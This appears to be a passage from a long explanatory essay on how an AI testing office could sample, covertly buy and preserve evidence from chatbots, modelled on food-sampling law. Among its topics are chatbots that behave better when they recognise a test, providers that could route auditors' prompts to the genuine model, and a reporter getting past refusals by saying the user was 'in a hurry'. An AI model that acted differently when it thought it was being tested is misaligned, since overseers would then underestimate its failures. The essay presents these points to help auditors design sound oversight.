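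Wright and colleagues therefore advise inspectors to decide what they want to know before they choose a sample size. An inspector who wants to measure a failure rate, rather than just detect a failure, has to choose an acceptable margin of error. To measure a 1% rate to within half a percentage point, their table gives 1,320 samples from a population of 10,000 items. For chatbot conversations, which are practically unlimited, the same method gives about 1,520, five times as many as detection needs. Rarer failures require far more tests. If a chatbot fails once in 10,000 conversations, about 30,000 random tests will probably catch a failure, but measuring the rate to within half its value takes around 154,000.

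All these figures assume that the grader makes no mistakes and that the tests are independent. A tester who asks one question 300 times learns a lot about that question, but much less about the product than a tester who asks 300 different questions.

For the gravest harms, detecting the failure may be enough to act on. An office that finds a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts doesn't need to know the failure rate first, but it will need the rate later to tell whether the company's fix has worked or whether a rival product is any better.

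### Which conversations to sample

An AI testing office could draw on three sources: real conversations, prompts (messages to the chatbot) that its own testers write, and chats that users donate. Each gives a different kind of failure rate.

Only a random sample of real conversations can directly estimate how often a product fails in ordinary use. The developer holds the complete list of conversations, so an outside office would need the developer's cooperation or a legal right to the data. Even a random sample can miss some users if it is drawn from only part of that list. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) analysed a random sample of a million conversations from the free and individual paid versions of Claude. It excluded business customers, so its figures do not cover another company's app built on the same model.

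Prompts written by testers are cheap, raise few privacy problems and can cover dangers that seldom come up in ordinary use, but the failure rate they give applies only to those prompts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which an updated model gave the desired kind of reply 91% of the time. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of all messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thinking. Multiplying that 0.05% by the test's 9% failure rate gives 45 mishandled messages per million, which is probably too high because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong. OpenAI says that the error rates do not represent average traffic, and an outsider can't tell how much lower the true figure is.

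Donated chats are real, but the people who donate them may not be typical users. WildChat, for example, is a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to a chatbot. Tamkin and colleagues found that it contained an unusual number of requests to write prompts for image generators. Another public collection, LMSYS, had more conversations in which people deliberately tested the model's abilities and limits.

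WildChat is nevertheless a fairly good guide to how often OpenAI's products fail. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compared failure rates on WildChat conversations with those in its own traffic, for kinds of failure ranging from common to about ten thousand times rarer. In 95% of cases, the WildChat rate was within a factor of about 11 of the rate in OpenAI's traffic. If WildChat predicts a rate of 1 in 10,000, the actual rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 110,000. That is precise enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but far too imprecise to tell whether an update has doubled the rate. An outside office could run such a test without seeing the company's logs, though it would be taking a risk in assuming that WildChat predicts another company's failures equally well.

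### What developers find in their own traffic

Developers already sample their users' conversations on a scale that no food authority could match. Clio, the tool that Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic, has an AI model summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and describes each group to staff without showing them the conversations. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, which an outside office could easily afford if it had the data.

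Clio finds patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is therefore not useful for spotting a single extreme case, and that it cannot prove a behaviour never happens.

Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study harmful influence on Claude's users in conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow, but it accounts only for chance. An initial filter meant to remove irrelevant conversations also discarded just over a tenth of those with a moderate or severe problem or warning sign. The figures also omit users who acted on a false belief but never mentioned it to the chatbot.

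In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, with some overlap between the groups. The shares of messages were smaller, at 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.03% respectively, so anyone who quotes such a rate has to say whether it counts people or messages. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, which would make 0.15% about 1.2 million people.

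These figures estimate how many people are at risk, but not how often the chatbot responds badly to them. OpenAI reports that its update cut undesirable replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%, but does not say how many remain. It also cautions that the estimates may change significantly as its methods improve, because a detector that catches most of these rare conversations will also flag many harmless ones.

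OpenAI has since started to use past traffic to test models before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They take a real conversation with an older model, remove that model's reply, and have the new model write its own. They then count the bad replies to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release. When the real rate of a problem later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had predicted the right direction 92% of the time, compared with 54%, close to chance, for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

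*OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a news summary, says that the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the formula above, a 95% chance of seeing even one example of behaviour at that rate would take about 600,000 messages.

### Aiming at the riskiest conversations

AI failures, like food failures, are more common in some categories than in others. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for harm in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. An office that sampled conversations at random would therefore spend about two fifths of its budget on this low-risk category.

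Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and 80% of the failures occur in the 1% of conversations that are about suicide. A million conversations would then include 100 failures, 80 of them among the 10,000 conversations about suicide. The failure rate in those conversations is 0.8%, so 373 tests there have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Random sampling from all conversations needs 29,956 tests for the same chance, about 80 times as many.

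The advantage disappears if the office tests the wrong subject. If the failures were concentrated in conversations about eating disorders, and conversations about suicide went wrong no more often than the rest, the failure rate for suicide conversations would be about 1 in 49,500. The 373 tests would have less than a 1% chance of finding a failure. Worse, the office might take the clean result as evidence that the product was safe.

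Random sampling exposed such a mistake at Anthropic, whose automatic safety filters target conversations that may break its rules. Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of conversations, had a separate AI model score how worrying each one was, and looked for groups where the scores and the filters disagreed. The filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of one group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Staff who read only flagged conversations would have seen the monster statistics but not the translations that the filters missed.

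Some of the people Wright and colleagues interviewed about food had a similar worry. They wanted more targeted sampling but warned against too much of it, because authorities learn about new risks from wider sampling.

### Dividing a budget between random and targeted tests

An office that can run 3,000 tests on this chatbot can calculate what each way of dividing them would achieve. Suppose the chatbot has a second, unsuspected fault that affects 1 in 1,000 of all conversations but never appears in those about suicide.

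| Targeted tests | Random tests | Chance of finding the suspected fault | Chance of finding the unsuspected fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 21% | 95% |
| 600 | 2,400 | 99% | 91% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | over 99.9% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 0 | over 99.9% | 0% |

The first 600 targeted tests raise the chance of finding the suspected fault from 21% to 99%, and reduce the chance of finding the other one by only four percentage points. Beyond that, more targeting barely improves the first chance and considerably reduces the second. The rates are invented, but the reasoning should apply more widely. It supports giving each suspect area enough tests to reveal a failure rate that would matter, and choosing the rest at random.

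A real office would have many suspect areas, and ten of them at 373 tests each would exceed this budget, so it would have to rank them by how serious the harm would be. Wright and colleagues suggest a way to do this for food, based on a Belgian system. For a high-risk product, an authority might want a 99% chance of detecting a 1% failure rate, which takes about 500 samples. For a medium-risk product, it might settle for a 95% chance of detecting a 5% rate, which takes 60.

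The office also has to keep the two sets of results apart when it publishes a failure rate. Suppose 600 targeted tests of the original chatbot, without the second fault, find five failures, while 2,400 random tests find none. Pooling them gives 5 in 3,000, or 0.17%, which is 17 times the true rate of 0.01%. The office should instead weight each result by its share of traffic. Conversations about suicide fail about 0.8% of the time but make up only 1% of the total, so they add about 0.008 percentage points to the overall rate. The random tests, with no failures, are consistent with a rate of up to about 0.12% in everything else. The office can therefore publish only a failure rate of roughly 0.8% for conversations about suicide and an overall rate that is probably no higher than 0.13%.

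The weighting only works if the office knows what share of conversations concern suicide. The developer can look this up, but an outsider would have to ask the developer or make a rough estimate from donated chats.

### When an update calls for new samples

Europe's random pesticide programme tests aubergines every three years, but a chatbot will change many times in that period. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditors should monitor AI continuously. They propose that an auditor set a limit on some kind of failure and keep estimating the risk that the system has exceeded it, as both the product and its users change. They acknowledge that this requires a measurable standard, and that safety has fewer of these than fairness, where regulations sometimes specify a number.

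A new underlying model should trigger the whole plan again, including both random and targeted tests, because almost any behaviour might have changed. A new filter or memory feature could justify a smaller round, with targeted tests in the areas it is most likely to affect and some random tests to look for side effects. Extra sampling also makes sense when people are about to use a product in new ways. Anthropic ran Clio on extra conversations after it released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, and again in the months before that year's US elections.

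Companies do not announce every change, so an office would also need to run some tests regularly. If it tolerated 1 failure in 1,000 conversations, it could run 1,000 random tests each week and investigate whenever five or more failed. If an unannounced change raised the failure rate to 5 in 1,000, the office would have a 56% chance of noticing within one week and an 81% chance within two. If the rate stayed at 1 in 1,000, five or more tests would fail by chance in about 0.4% of weeks, so the office would have about a 17% chance of at least one false alarm over a year. The betting method that Dai and colleagues apply to complaints could keep the risk of a false alarm below a fixed limit, however long the monitoring went on.

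Random tests are much too slow for detecting changes in rarer failures. If an update doubled the overall failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, an office would need about 235,000 random conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it tested only conversations about suicide, and the failure rate there doubled from 0.8% to 1.6%, it would need only about 2,900 with each version. OpenAI's difficult prompts were also targeted, but they predicted the direction of change little better than chance, so the office's tests should resemble what people in distress write, perhaps with donated conversations as a starting point.

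## Obtaining the AI system that users actually get

A butcher who knows an officer is coming for a sample can hand over the best mince in the shop, so councils often buy food as an ordinary customer would. According to Wakefield Council's *Food sampling*, the council buys samples anonymously, and an officer taking a formal sample may either act as a customer or identify themselves first. Buying also shows what the customer receives, which can differ from what the seller advertises. In its 2025/26 retail survey, the Food Standards Agency found 14 cases in which food ordered online arrived with a "may contain" allergen warning that buyers could not have seen when they ordered.

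Manufacturers have also built machines that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran more cleanly in them than on the road. Vadlamani and colleagues cite this scandal, and a 1990s legal dispute over a software speed test called CaffeineMark, to show that companies can manipulate benchmarks. An AI company could do this more easily than most, because it can change what one account receives without affecting the others.

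### Meta's special version of Llama 4

The best-known case of an AI supplier providing a special version for testing involves a public leaderboard. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. It entered a different version in LMArena, a website that shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same question and ranks models by which answers people prefer. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, attributed the model's score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version".

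Meta told the technology site The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that the one on the leaderboard was optimised for chat. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard did not expressly forbid custom versions and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. But readers could not tell from the leaderboard that the score did not apply to the free model.

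LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version and tightened its policies. The Decoder (2025) found that the special version gave longer answers in these comparisons, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The public version did much worse: Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a post that puts it in 32nd place.

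Given what Meta disclosed, people can disagree about whether this was cheating. Either way, LMArena could have avoided the problem by downloading the public model itself, as an officer takes a jar from the shelf instead of accepting one from the manufacturer.

### Buying a chatbot over the counter

To test the chatbot that gave the paracetamol advice, an office would begin by opening ordinary accounts. Testers would use email addresses and payment cards that don't name the office, and connect through home broadband or mobile networks. They would also spread out their questions, because no ordinary customer asks about cold remedies 300 times in an hour.

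Most of the questions should go through the consumer app or website. Developers can also reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts and receive replies. Testing through the API is much faster, but it may leave out the app's instructions, filters and memory. Some tests should still use the API, because other companies build their apps on it and a fault that appears in both places probably comes from the model.

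Location matters because companies introduce some features country by country. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a feature that gives ChatGPT users in the United States official information on voter registration, deadlines and polling places. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that directs American users to a similar service, with a Brazilian version to follow. A tester in Leeds could easily miss both. Language can also matter. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) examines language gaps in chatbots' answers to election questions.

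The office needs both free and paid accounts because they may get different models. It also needs new accounts with an empty memory and accounts with a believable history, built up over several weeks of ordinary use. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how much AI answers about elections vary between users. The researchers told Hsu it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

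Two subscription levels, three regions, two kinds of account history and two channels (app and API) make 24 combinations. If the office divides 288 test questions equally, each combination gets 12. A fault that spoils one answer in ten, but only in one combination, then has a 28% chance of going undetected (0.9^12). The office would usually do better to concentrate on the combinations that most people use and to run about 30 tests on any other that causes particular concern.

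For each question, the tester should record the time, the account's subscription and region, the settings, and the displayed model name and version. The laboratories in the Food Standards Agency's survey used reference numbers and photographs of batch codes for a similar purpose. A recording of the whole screen is better than a copy of the text, because a banner or warning beside the answer is part of what the user gets. The tester could also repeat the same ten questions every morning and evening. If the answers changed sharply within a day, the company may have updated the product during the test.

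### Seven chatbots and the voting questions

A dispute over an American test shows why the choice between app and API matters. In October 2026 the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using questions that real voters ask. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Mode and AI Overviews. The broadcaster NPR reported the results on 2 November, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the NPR report.

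Of the answers on voting logistics, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If every product answered the same number of questions, an average of about 7% of the other four products' answers must have been wrong or outdated. In one answer about a Michigan congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

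Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers did part of their work through the API. The objection is reasonable because several of the safeguards Anthropic described, including the election banner and standing instructions on political neutrality, belong to its consumer app, Claude.ai. The banner might lead a voter who was given a wrong date to the right one, though the neutrality instructions would not correct the error.

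Web search probably matters more for accuracy. A model is trained on text collected up to a certain date, so its answers can't reflect later changes unless it looks them up. In April, Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on more than 600 prompts about the midterms, and they searched the web 92% and 95% of the time, respectively. A tester who used the API with search switched off could find real errors but learn little about what voters saw.

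The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web responses internally and found them comparable. That would largely answer the objection if the comparison used enough questions. Suppose Claude's true error rate was 33% through the API and 20% on the website. With 50 questions through each, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about a third of the time. The testers would need about 170 questions through each for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need fewer if they put the same questions to both, because question difficulty would then be the same for both.

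Companies made a similar objection before the 2024 American elections. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that none of the answers it collected from GPT-4 mentioned CanIVote.org, although OpenAI had promised to direct users there. Meta dismissed the test, saying that the public uses other products. An office could avoid most of these objections by basing its published failure rates on tests of the app and reporting API results separately.

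An auditor would also have to record the date of each test. OpenAI announced its feature for official voting information on 20 October, so someone who tested ChatGPT early that month may have used a version without it.

### How hard the tester may push

NPR also ran its own test, in which a reporter's wording made a large difference. It asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about races in New York on behalf of an invented liberal, conservative and independent voter. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. NPR got around most of the refusals by saying that the user was "in a hurry", and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had produced lists for both the liberal and the conservative, though none had produced one for the independent.

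OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Figures for Claude give this some support. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations were about elections or voting, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue.

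Still, being in a hurry is ordinary, and a tester who stopped at the first reply would have recorded five refusals and missed the fault. NPR's result establishes that some chatbots stop refusing under mild pressure, but it can't be used to estimate how often voters receive such lists. An office should decide beforehand how many follow-up messages a tester may send and what kind of pressure is allowed, then use the same script for every product. Neutral wording also matters. Bot Mutiny reports that when Dewey Square's researchers repeated opponents' criticisms of a candidate, the chatbots generally turned to less trustworthy sources.

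### Checking which model is answering

Even an honest test purchase can leave the tester unsure what they have bought. Many companies sell access to the same model, each through its own endpoint (the internet address where customers' programs send prompts). A company can save money by substituting a cheaper model or by "quantising" the advertised one, which means storing its numbers less precisely.

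Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted reference copy. One reply proves nothing, because even the genuine model varies its wording, so the test compares the two collections statistically. It lines up pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match, then calculates:

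*D* = (average match between two reference replies) + (average match between two endpoint replies) − 2 × (average match between one of each)

If both collections come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to zero. Suppose that two reference replies match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint replies at 14, and a mixed pair at 9. Then *D* = 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle the replies into two random piles many times and recalculate *D* each time. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a *D* of 8 or more, the endpoint is probably serving something different.

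With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the method had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantisation or a hidden watermark. It detected a switch to a different model almost every time, except between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the method to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, and it flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider, Perplexity, failed every test. Its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did.

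A flag does not prove fraud, since a wrongly implemented setting can also change the output. Honest providers also choose different levels of randomness, penalties for repetition and standing instructions, usually without saying so. *API-TAIL*, a paper from October 2026, adjusts Gao and colleagues' test and a later one to tolerate such legitimate differences. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a provider that sent 10% of its traffic to a substitute.

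The paper's own method runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest changes in settings tend to shift all the replies together, so the method corrects for that shift, then counts the replies that still look out of place. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions, it had at least a 69% chance of catching 10% substitution with 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents. But in one combination, where the substitute was an older release of the same model, it never caught the substitution, even with 400 requests.

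An outside office can't run this method on ChatGPT or Claude, because it has no copy of the model. It could use Gao and colleagues' test to compare an endpoint's replies with those from a month earlier and find out whether something had changed. Comparing an app with an API is harder, since the app's standing instructions alter the text even if the model is the same. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that such differences can cause a text-based test to wrongly flag an honest provider. Its own test instead uses which tools a model chooses in a given situation, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of models tried.

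*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on identity checks alone. It examines "shadow APIs", resellers that offer unofficial access to well-known models. At two of them, a product sold as GPT-5 matched the "fingerprint" (characteristic output) of a small Chinese model, glm-4-9b-chat, yet its accuracy on a mathematics test was only 2 to 8 percentage points lower than that of the real GPT-5. Such a small model would be unlikely to do so well, so either the fingerprint was wrong or the resellers used more than one model. At three resellers, the product sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint, but its accuracy on sensitive subjects fell by roughly 47%. An office therefore still has to test a model's behaviour after confirming its identity.

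### Companies that could treat testers differently

A dishonest provider might also recognise the audit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a provider can send auditors' prompts to the genuine model if they look unusual, and everyone else's to a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of silent downgrades and model switches, and an experiment in which researchers tuned a weaker model to fool a fingerprinting audit. The downgrades have happened in the market. Both ways of evading auditors are possible, but this does not show that large AI companies use them.

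An office could check whether it gets the same system as ordinary users by using two sets of accounts, one openly registered in its own name and one covert. Testers would ask the same questions through both at the same time. If the chatbot gave bad medical advice 10% of the time to the covert accounts but only 3% of the time to the open ones, about 195 questions through each set would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Any gap would need further investigation before anyone accused the company, because an innocent difference between the accounts, such as their age or history, might explain it.

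### When the model itself recognises a test

Covert accounts hide the tester from the company, but the model may still detect a test from the conversation itself. Test questions are often tidier than real ones. They may involve an invented company with an implausibly convenient secret, or resemble published benchmarks from the model's training text. If a model behaves better when it appears to recognise a test, the office will underestimate how often it fails.

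Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of the conversations it treats as real and in 0.1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 90% of the office's questions as tests, the office will measure a failure rate of 0.19%, about a fifth of the true rate. If the office instead copies its prompts from real conversations, and the chatbot recognises only 10% of them as tests, the office will measure 0.91%, which is close enough for most purposes. These figures are invented, and the actual effect will vary with the model and the subject.

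Indirect evidence suggests that real prompts help. OpenAI's replayed user conversations predicted changes after release much better than its deliberately difficult prompts did. Some of that advantage may come from models failing to recognise the replayed conversations as tests, but the difficult prompts also covered a narrower and stranger range of situations, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

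Even with real prompts, some clues that the chatbot is being tested remain. A conversation from March may mention events that are out of date by October, and a scripted tester may not react when the chatbot says something odd. The problem is probably worst for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. A tester can copy a user's question about paracetamol word for word, but would find it much harder to fake a convincing inbox with years of messages and working links.

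To measure how much more accurately the chatbot answers when it detects an exam, the office could ask each question twice, once in a real user's untidy wording and once in the style of an exam. If the chatbot made many more mistakes with the untidy version, it might be detecting the exam, or untidy questions might just be harder for it. A developer can look for signs of detection in the model's internal workings or its full written reasoning, neither of which an ordinary customer can usually see.

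### The limits of covert testing

Unlike a food officer, an AI tester has no statutory power to buy under cover. Companies' terms of service often forbid collecting answers automatically, and some forbid giving false account details. Testing by hand avoids the ban on automation but is slow. At three minutes a question, the 2,995 tests needed to look for a 1-in-1,000 failure would take one person about 150 hours, or four weeks.

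A company may also close the office's test accounts. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for breaches of its election rules and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Twenty covert accounts that all request fake election news would look much like the campaigns this team is trying to stop. If the company closes the accounts that ask the most dangerous questions, the remaining results will make the product look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on how it would have answered those questions. The office should therefore record each ban as a result. A ban may show that a safeguard works, and a tester who opens a new account for every harmful request would never discover if real users lose access after their second one.

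Some requests are unsuitable for covert testing. A tester who asks for sexual images of a child could commit a crime if the request succeeds, and one who obtains workable instructions for a weapon has created a dangerous document. An agent that fails a test may harm a stranger, for example by sending a threatening email to a real address. For these cases the office would need a secure test environment and probably the developer's help. Because the developer would then know about the test, the office could send harmless requests from ordinary accounts to check that the public product has the same version and settings as the one tested.

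## Who holds the sample and how it is kept

Once an officer has taken a jar of sauce, the shop cannot see what happens to it. If the public analyst finds peanut, the shop might argue that the council mixed up two jars or that the laboratory contaminated the sauce. English law therefore ensures that, whenever possible, the council does not hold the only sample.

### Dividing a food sample

Regulation 7 of *The Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations 2013* applies when an officer decides that a sample needs chemical analysis. The officer divides the sample into three parts, puts each in a suitable container if necessary, then seals and labels each one. One part goes to the owner as soon as reasonably practicable, with notice that the sample will be analysed. The officer submits another part for analysis and keeps the last.

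The seal makes tampering easier to detect, and the label helps the laboratory tell one shop's sauce from another's. The owner's part protects the business against a mistake by the analyst, because another laboratory can test it. According to Business Companion, the person in charge of the premises selects this part, so the officer can't decide which one the business gets. The retained part is for disputes. By the time a dispute arises, each side has opened its own container and may not trust the other's, so the Government Chemist tests the unopened one.

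A stored part of a sample is useful only if it doesn't spoil. Business Companion advises businesses to freeze meat and dairy products, keep dried goods at room temperature, and record where they put the sample. IFST, a professional body for food scientists, warns that food kept for a long time before testing may no longer represent the original product.

The parts also need to be alike. An officer can stir a sauce before dividing it, but if opening sealed containers would impede a proper analysis, the officer sorts them into three lots and treats each lot as a part. Suppose peanut reached half the jars in a large batch. If each lot contains one jar and the analyst finds peanut, the retained jar still has a 50% chance of being clean. With four jars in each lot, the chance that all four retained jars are clean falls to about 6% (0.5^4). The Food Standards Agency took a similar precaution when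 it tested cumin for mould toxins, which are unevenly distributed. Its shoppers bought at least four packets from the same batch, and the laboratory blended them.

Regulation 7(4) lets the officer submit the sample whole, after notifying the owner, if dividing it is not reasonably practicable or is likely to impede a proper analysis. Business Companion's examples include samples that are too small to split and tests of whether meat has previously been frozen, which rule out storing spare portions. The business then has no part of its own to test, so it depends more on the analyst's work.

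The "owner" of a jar on a shelf is whoever appears to the officer to own it at the time, usually the shop. An AI scheme that copied this rule would notify the company whose app gave the bad answer. If that company had built its app on another developer's model, it probably couldn't preserve the model or the developer's filters, so the office would need to notify the developer too.

### The chat and the system that produced it

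A jar of sauce contains the substance in dispute, but a record of a chatbot's answer doesn't include the system needed to produce that answer again. The record and the system need different kinds of protection.

The record is the chat in which the user asked about paracetamol. The user, the developer and the laboratory can each keep a complete, exact copy. But anyone can also alter the text, since tools built into an ordinary web browser let a user change the words on their own screen and take a screenshot. A transcript alone is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot gave the answer.

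The answer depends on the deployed system, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and on any web pages the system found that day. The developer controls the system and may replace any part of it in the next update. A web page may be on someone else's server, so the developer can lose access to it unless the developer saves a copy.

Even a perfectly preserved system may not repeat an answer word for word. The developer can remove one source of variation by recording the random numbers used to choose each word. But tiny rounding differences remain, which can depend on how many other requests the computers are handling, and a single changed word can alter everything after it. The tester should therefore measure how often the preserved system gives dangerous advice. If it recommends taking both medicines in 30 of 300 replays, the complaint is credible even if none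 of the 30 exactly matches the user's copy.

Unlike food, outputs can be copied, so it is better to give everyone the full set. If an office splits 300 answers into three lots of 100, a fault that affects 1% of answers has only a 63% chance of appearing in any one lot, compared with 95% in the full set. The difficult part is keeping a system that can produce more answers.

### Four possible custodians

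An office could leave the evidence with the user, the developer, or the regulator and its laboratory. It could also use an escrow service, an independent company that holds a deposit and releases it only under agreed conditions. Businesses already use escrow for software source code, so they can maintain a program if its supplier fails.

| Custodian | What it can prove | What it can hide or lose | Privacy cost | Expense |
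|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | What appeared on the screen, if others trust the copy | May edit the chat, delete it or lose the device | Low, because nobody new reads it | Almost none |
| Developer | The full exchange, the product version and any filter decisions | May alter or delete records, or go out of business | Moderate: it already has the chat, but keeping it longer increases the risk of a leak | Low for text, high for keeping old systems ready to run |
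| Regulator or laboratory | What its own testers received | May lose files, and can't recreate the product after an update | High for users' chats, low for staff-written tests | Moderate: staff and secure storage |
| Escrow service | That a deposit has not changed since a given date | May lose the deposit, and can't tell whether it was genuine to begin with | Low if it can't read the deposit | Fees, and very high security costs for model weights |

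The user is a good first custodian because their copy exists before the developer knows about the complaint. The developer can supply information the user never saw, but it has an interest in the result. It may also find its own records hard to use. In 2025, for example, privacy limits slowed Anthropic's engineers when they were looking for faults. A testing laboratory can best vouch for conversations its own staff conducted.

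Escrow helps if the service can't read what it holds. The office could encrypt the deposit and divide the key among itself, the developer and the referee so that any two of them can open it. One way to do this is to make the key the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and to give each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points are enough to work out the line and the key, but one point alone doesn't rule out any possible key. The office could not read the chat alone, but the office and the referee could open it together if the developer refused to help.

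None of the four holders is adequate alone. The best arrangement is probably for the user and the developer to keep their own copies, the laboratory to keep its tests, and an escrow service to hold a sealed copy of everything that might later be disputed.

### Proving that a chat is genuine

The office can seal a digital file with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code for a file of any length. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same code. A timestamping service can sign the hash together with the time, without seeing the file.

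A timestamped hash of a file proves that the file existed at that time and, if the hash still matches, that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the chatbot wrote the text, because someone could have forged or edited it before it was hashed. If a user has a conversation on Monday and the office hashes it on Friday, the user has had four days to edit it. A hash can also reveal a short message, since someone could hash likely guesses until one matched. Adding a long random number to the message before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

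Developers could use hashes to make their own logs harder to rewrite. A developer would hash each of the day's chats, combine the hashes in pairs and hash the results, repeat this until one hash remained, and then publish it. Showing that a chat was among 100 million would require only 27 other hashes, or less than a kilobyte of data. Public logs of websites' security certificates work in much the same way. The developer could still record a false version from the start, so users would need their own copies for comparison.

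A digital signature would be stronger evidence. The developer would sign each exchange with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. Email services commonly sign messages in a similar way. The signature would have to cover the question as well as the answer. Otherwise a user could ask whether paracetamol is safe to take with orange juice, then attach the signed "yes" to the question about the cold remedy. It should also cover earlier messages and custom instructions, because the user may have told the chatbot to answer "yes" to everything.

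Signatures depend on the developer's cooperation, and even a valid one doesn't prove which model produced the text, because a developer could sign an answer from a cheaper model under the advertised model's name. The office would still need the statistical identity checks it uses on test purchases.

Another method, TLSNotary, can prove that a web session came from a particular server without the company's help. It adds an independent notary to the session because a browser and a website normally share the keys that protect their messages, so a user could forge a record that looked just as authentic as a real one. The notary shares control of the browser's keys during the session but cannot read the messages. The notary then signs a sealed record, and the user can later reveal all or part of it.

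Having a notary certify the exchange as it happens would suit professional testers, who know in advance that they may need proof. It can't help a user who realises the next day that the advice was wrong. It also adds delay and requires trust that the notary and the tester have not colluded. The office should insist on seeing the whole exchange, because a tester who can reveal selected parts could leave out the message that provoked the answer.

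### Keeping the old model

Storing a model is cheap. One with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Running it is much more expensive because it needs specialised computers and compatible software. Keeping it secure is also expensive, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so a later investigation would not depend on someone having foreseen the complaint. But the commitment doesn't give a regulator access, and the product people used included more than the weights. Another significant limit is that the commitment doesn't extend beyond the company's lifetime.

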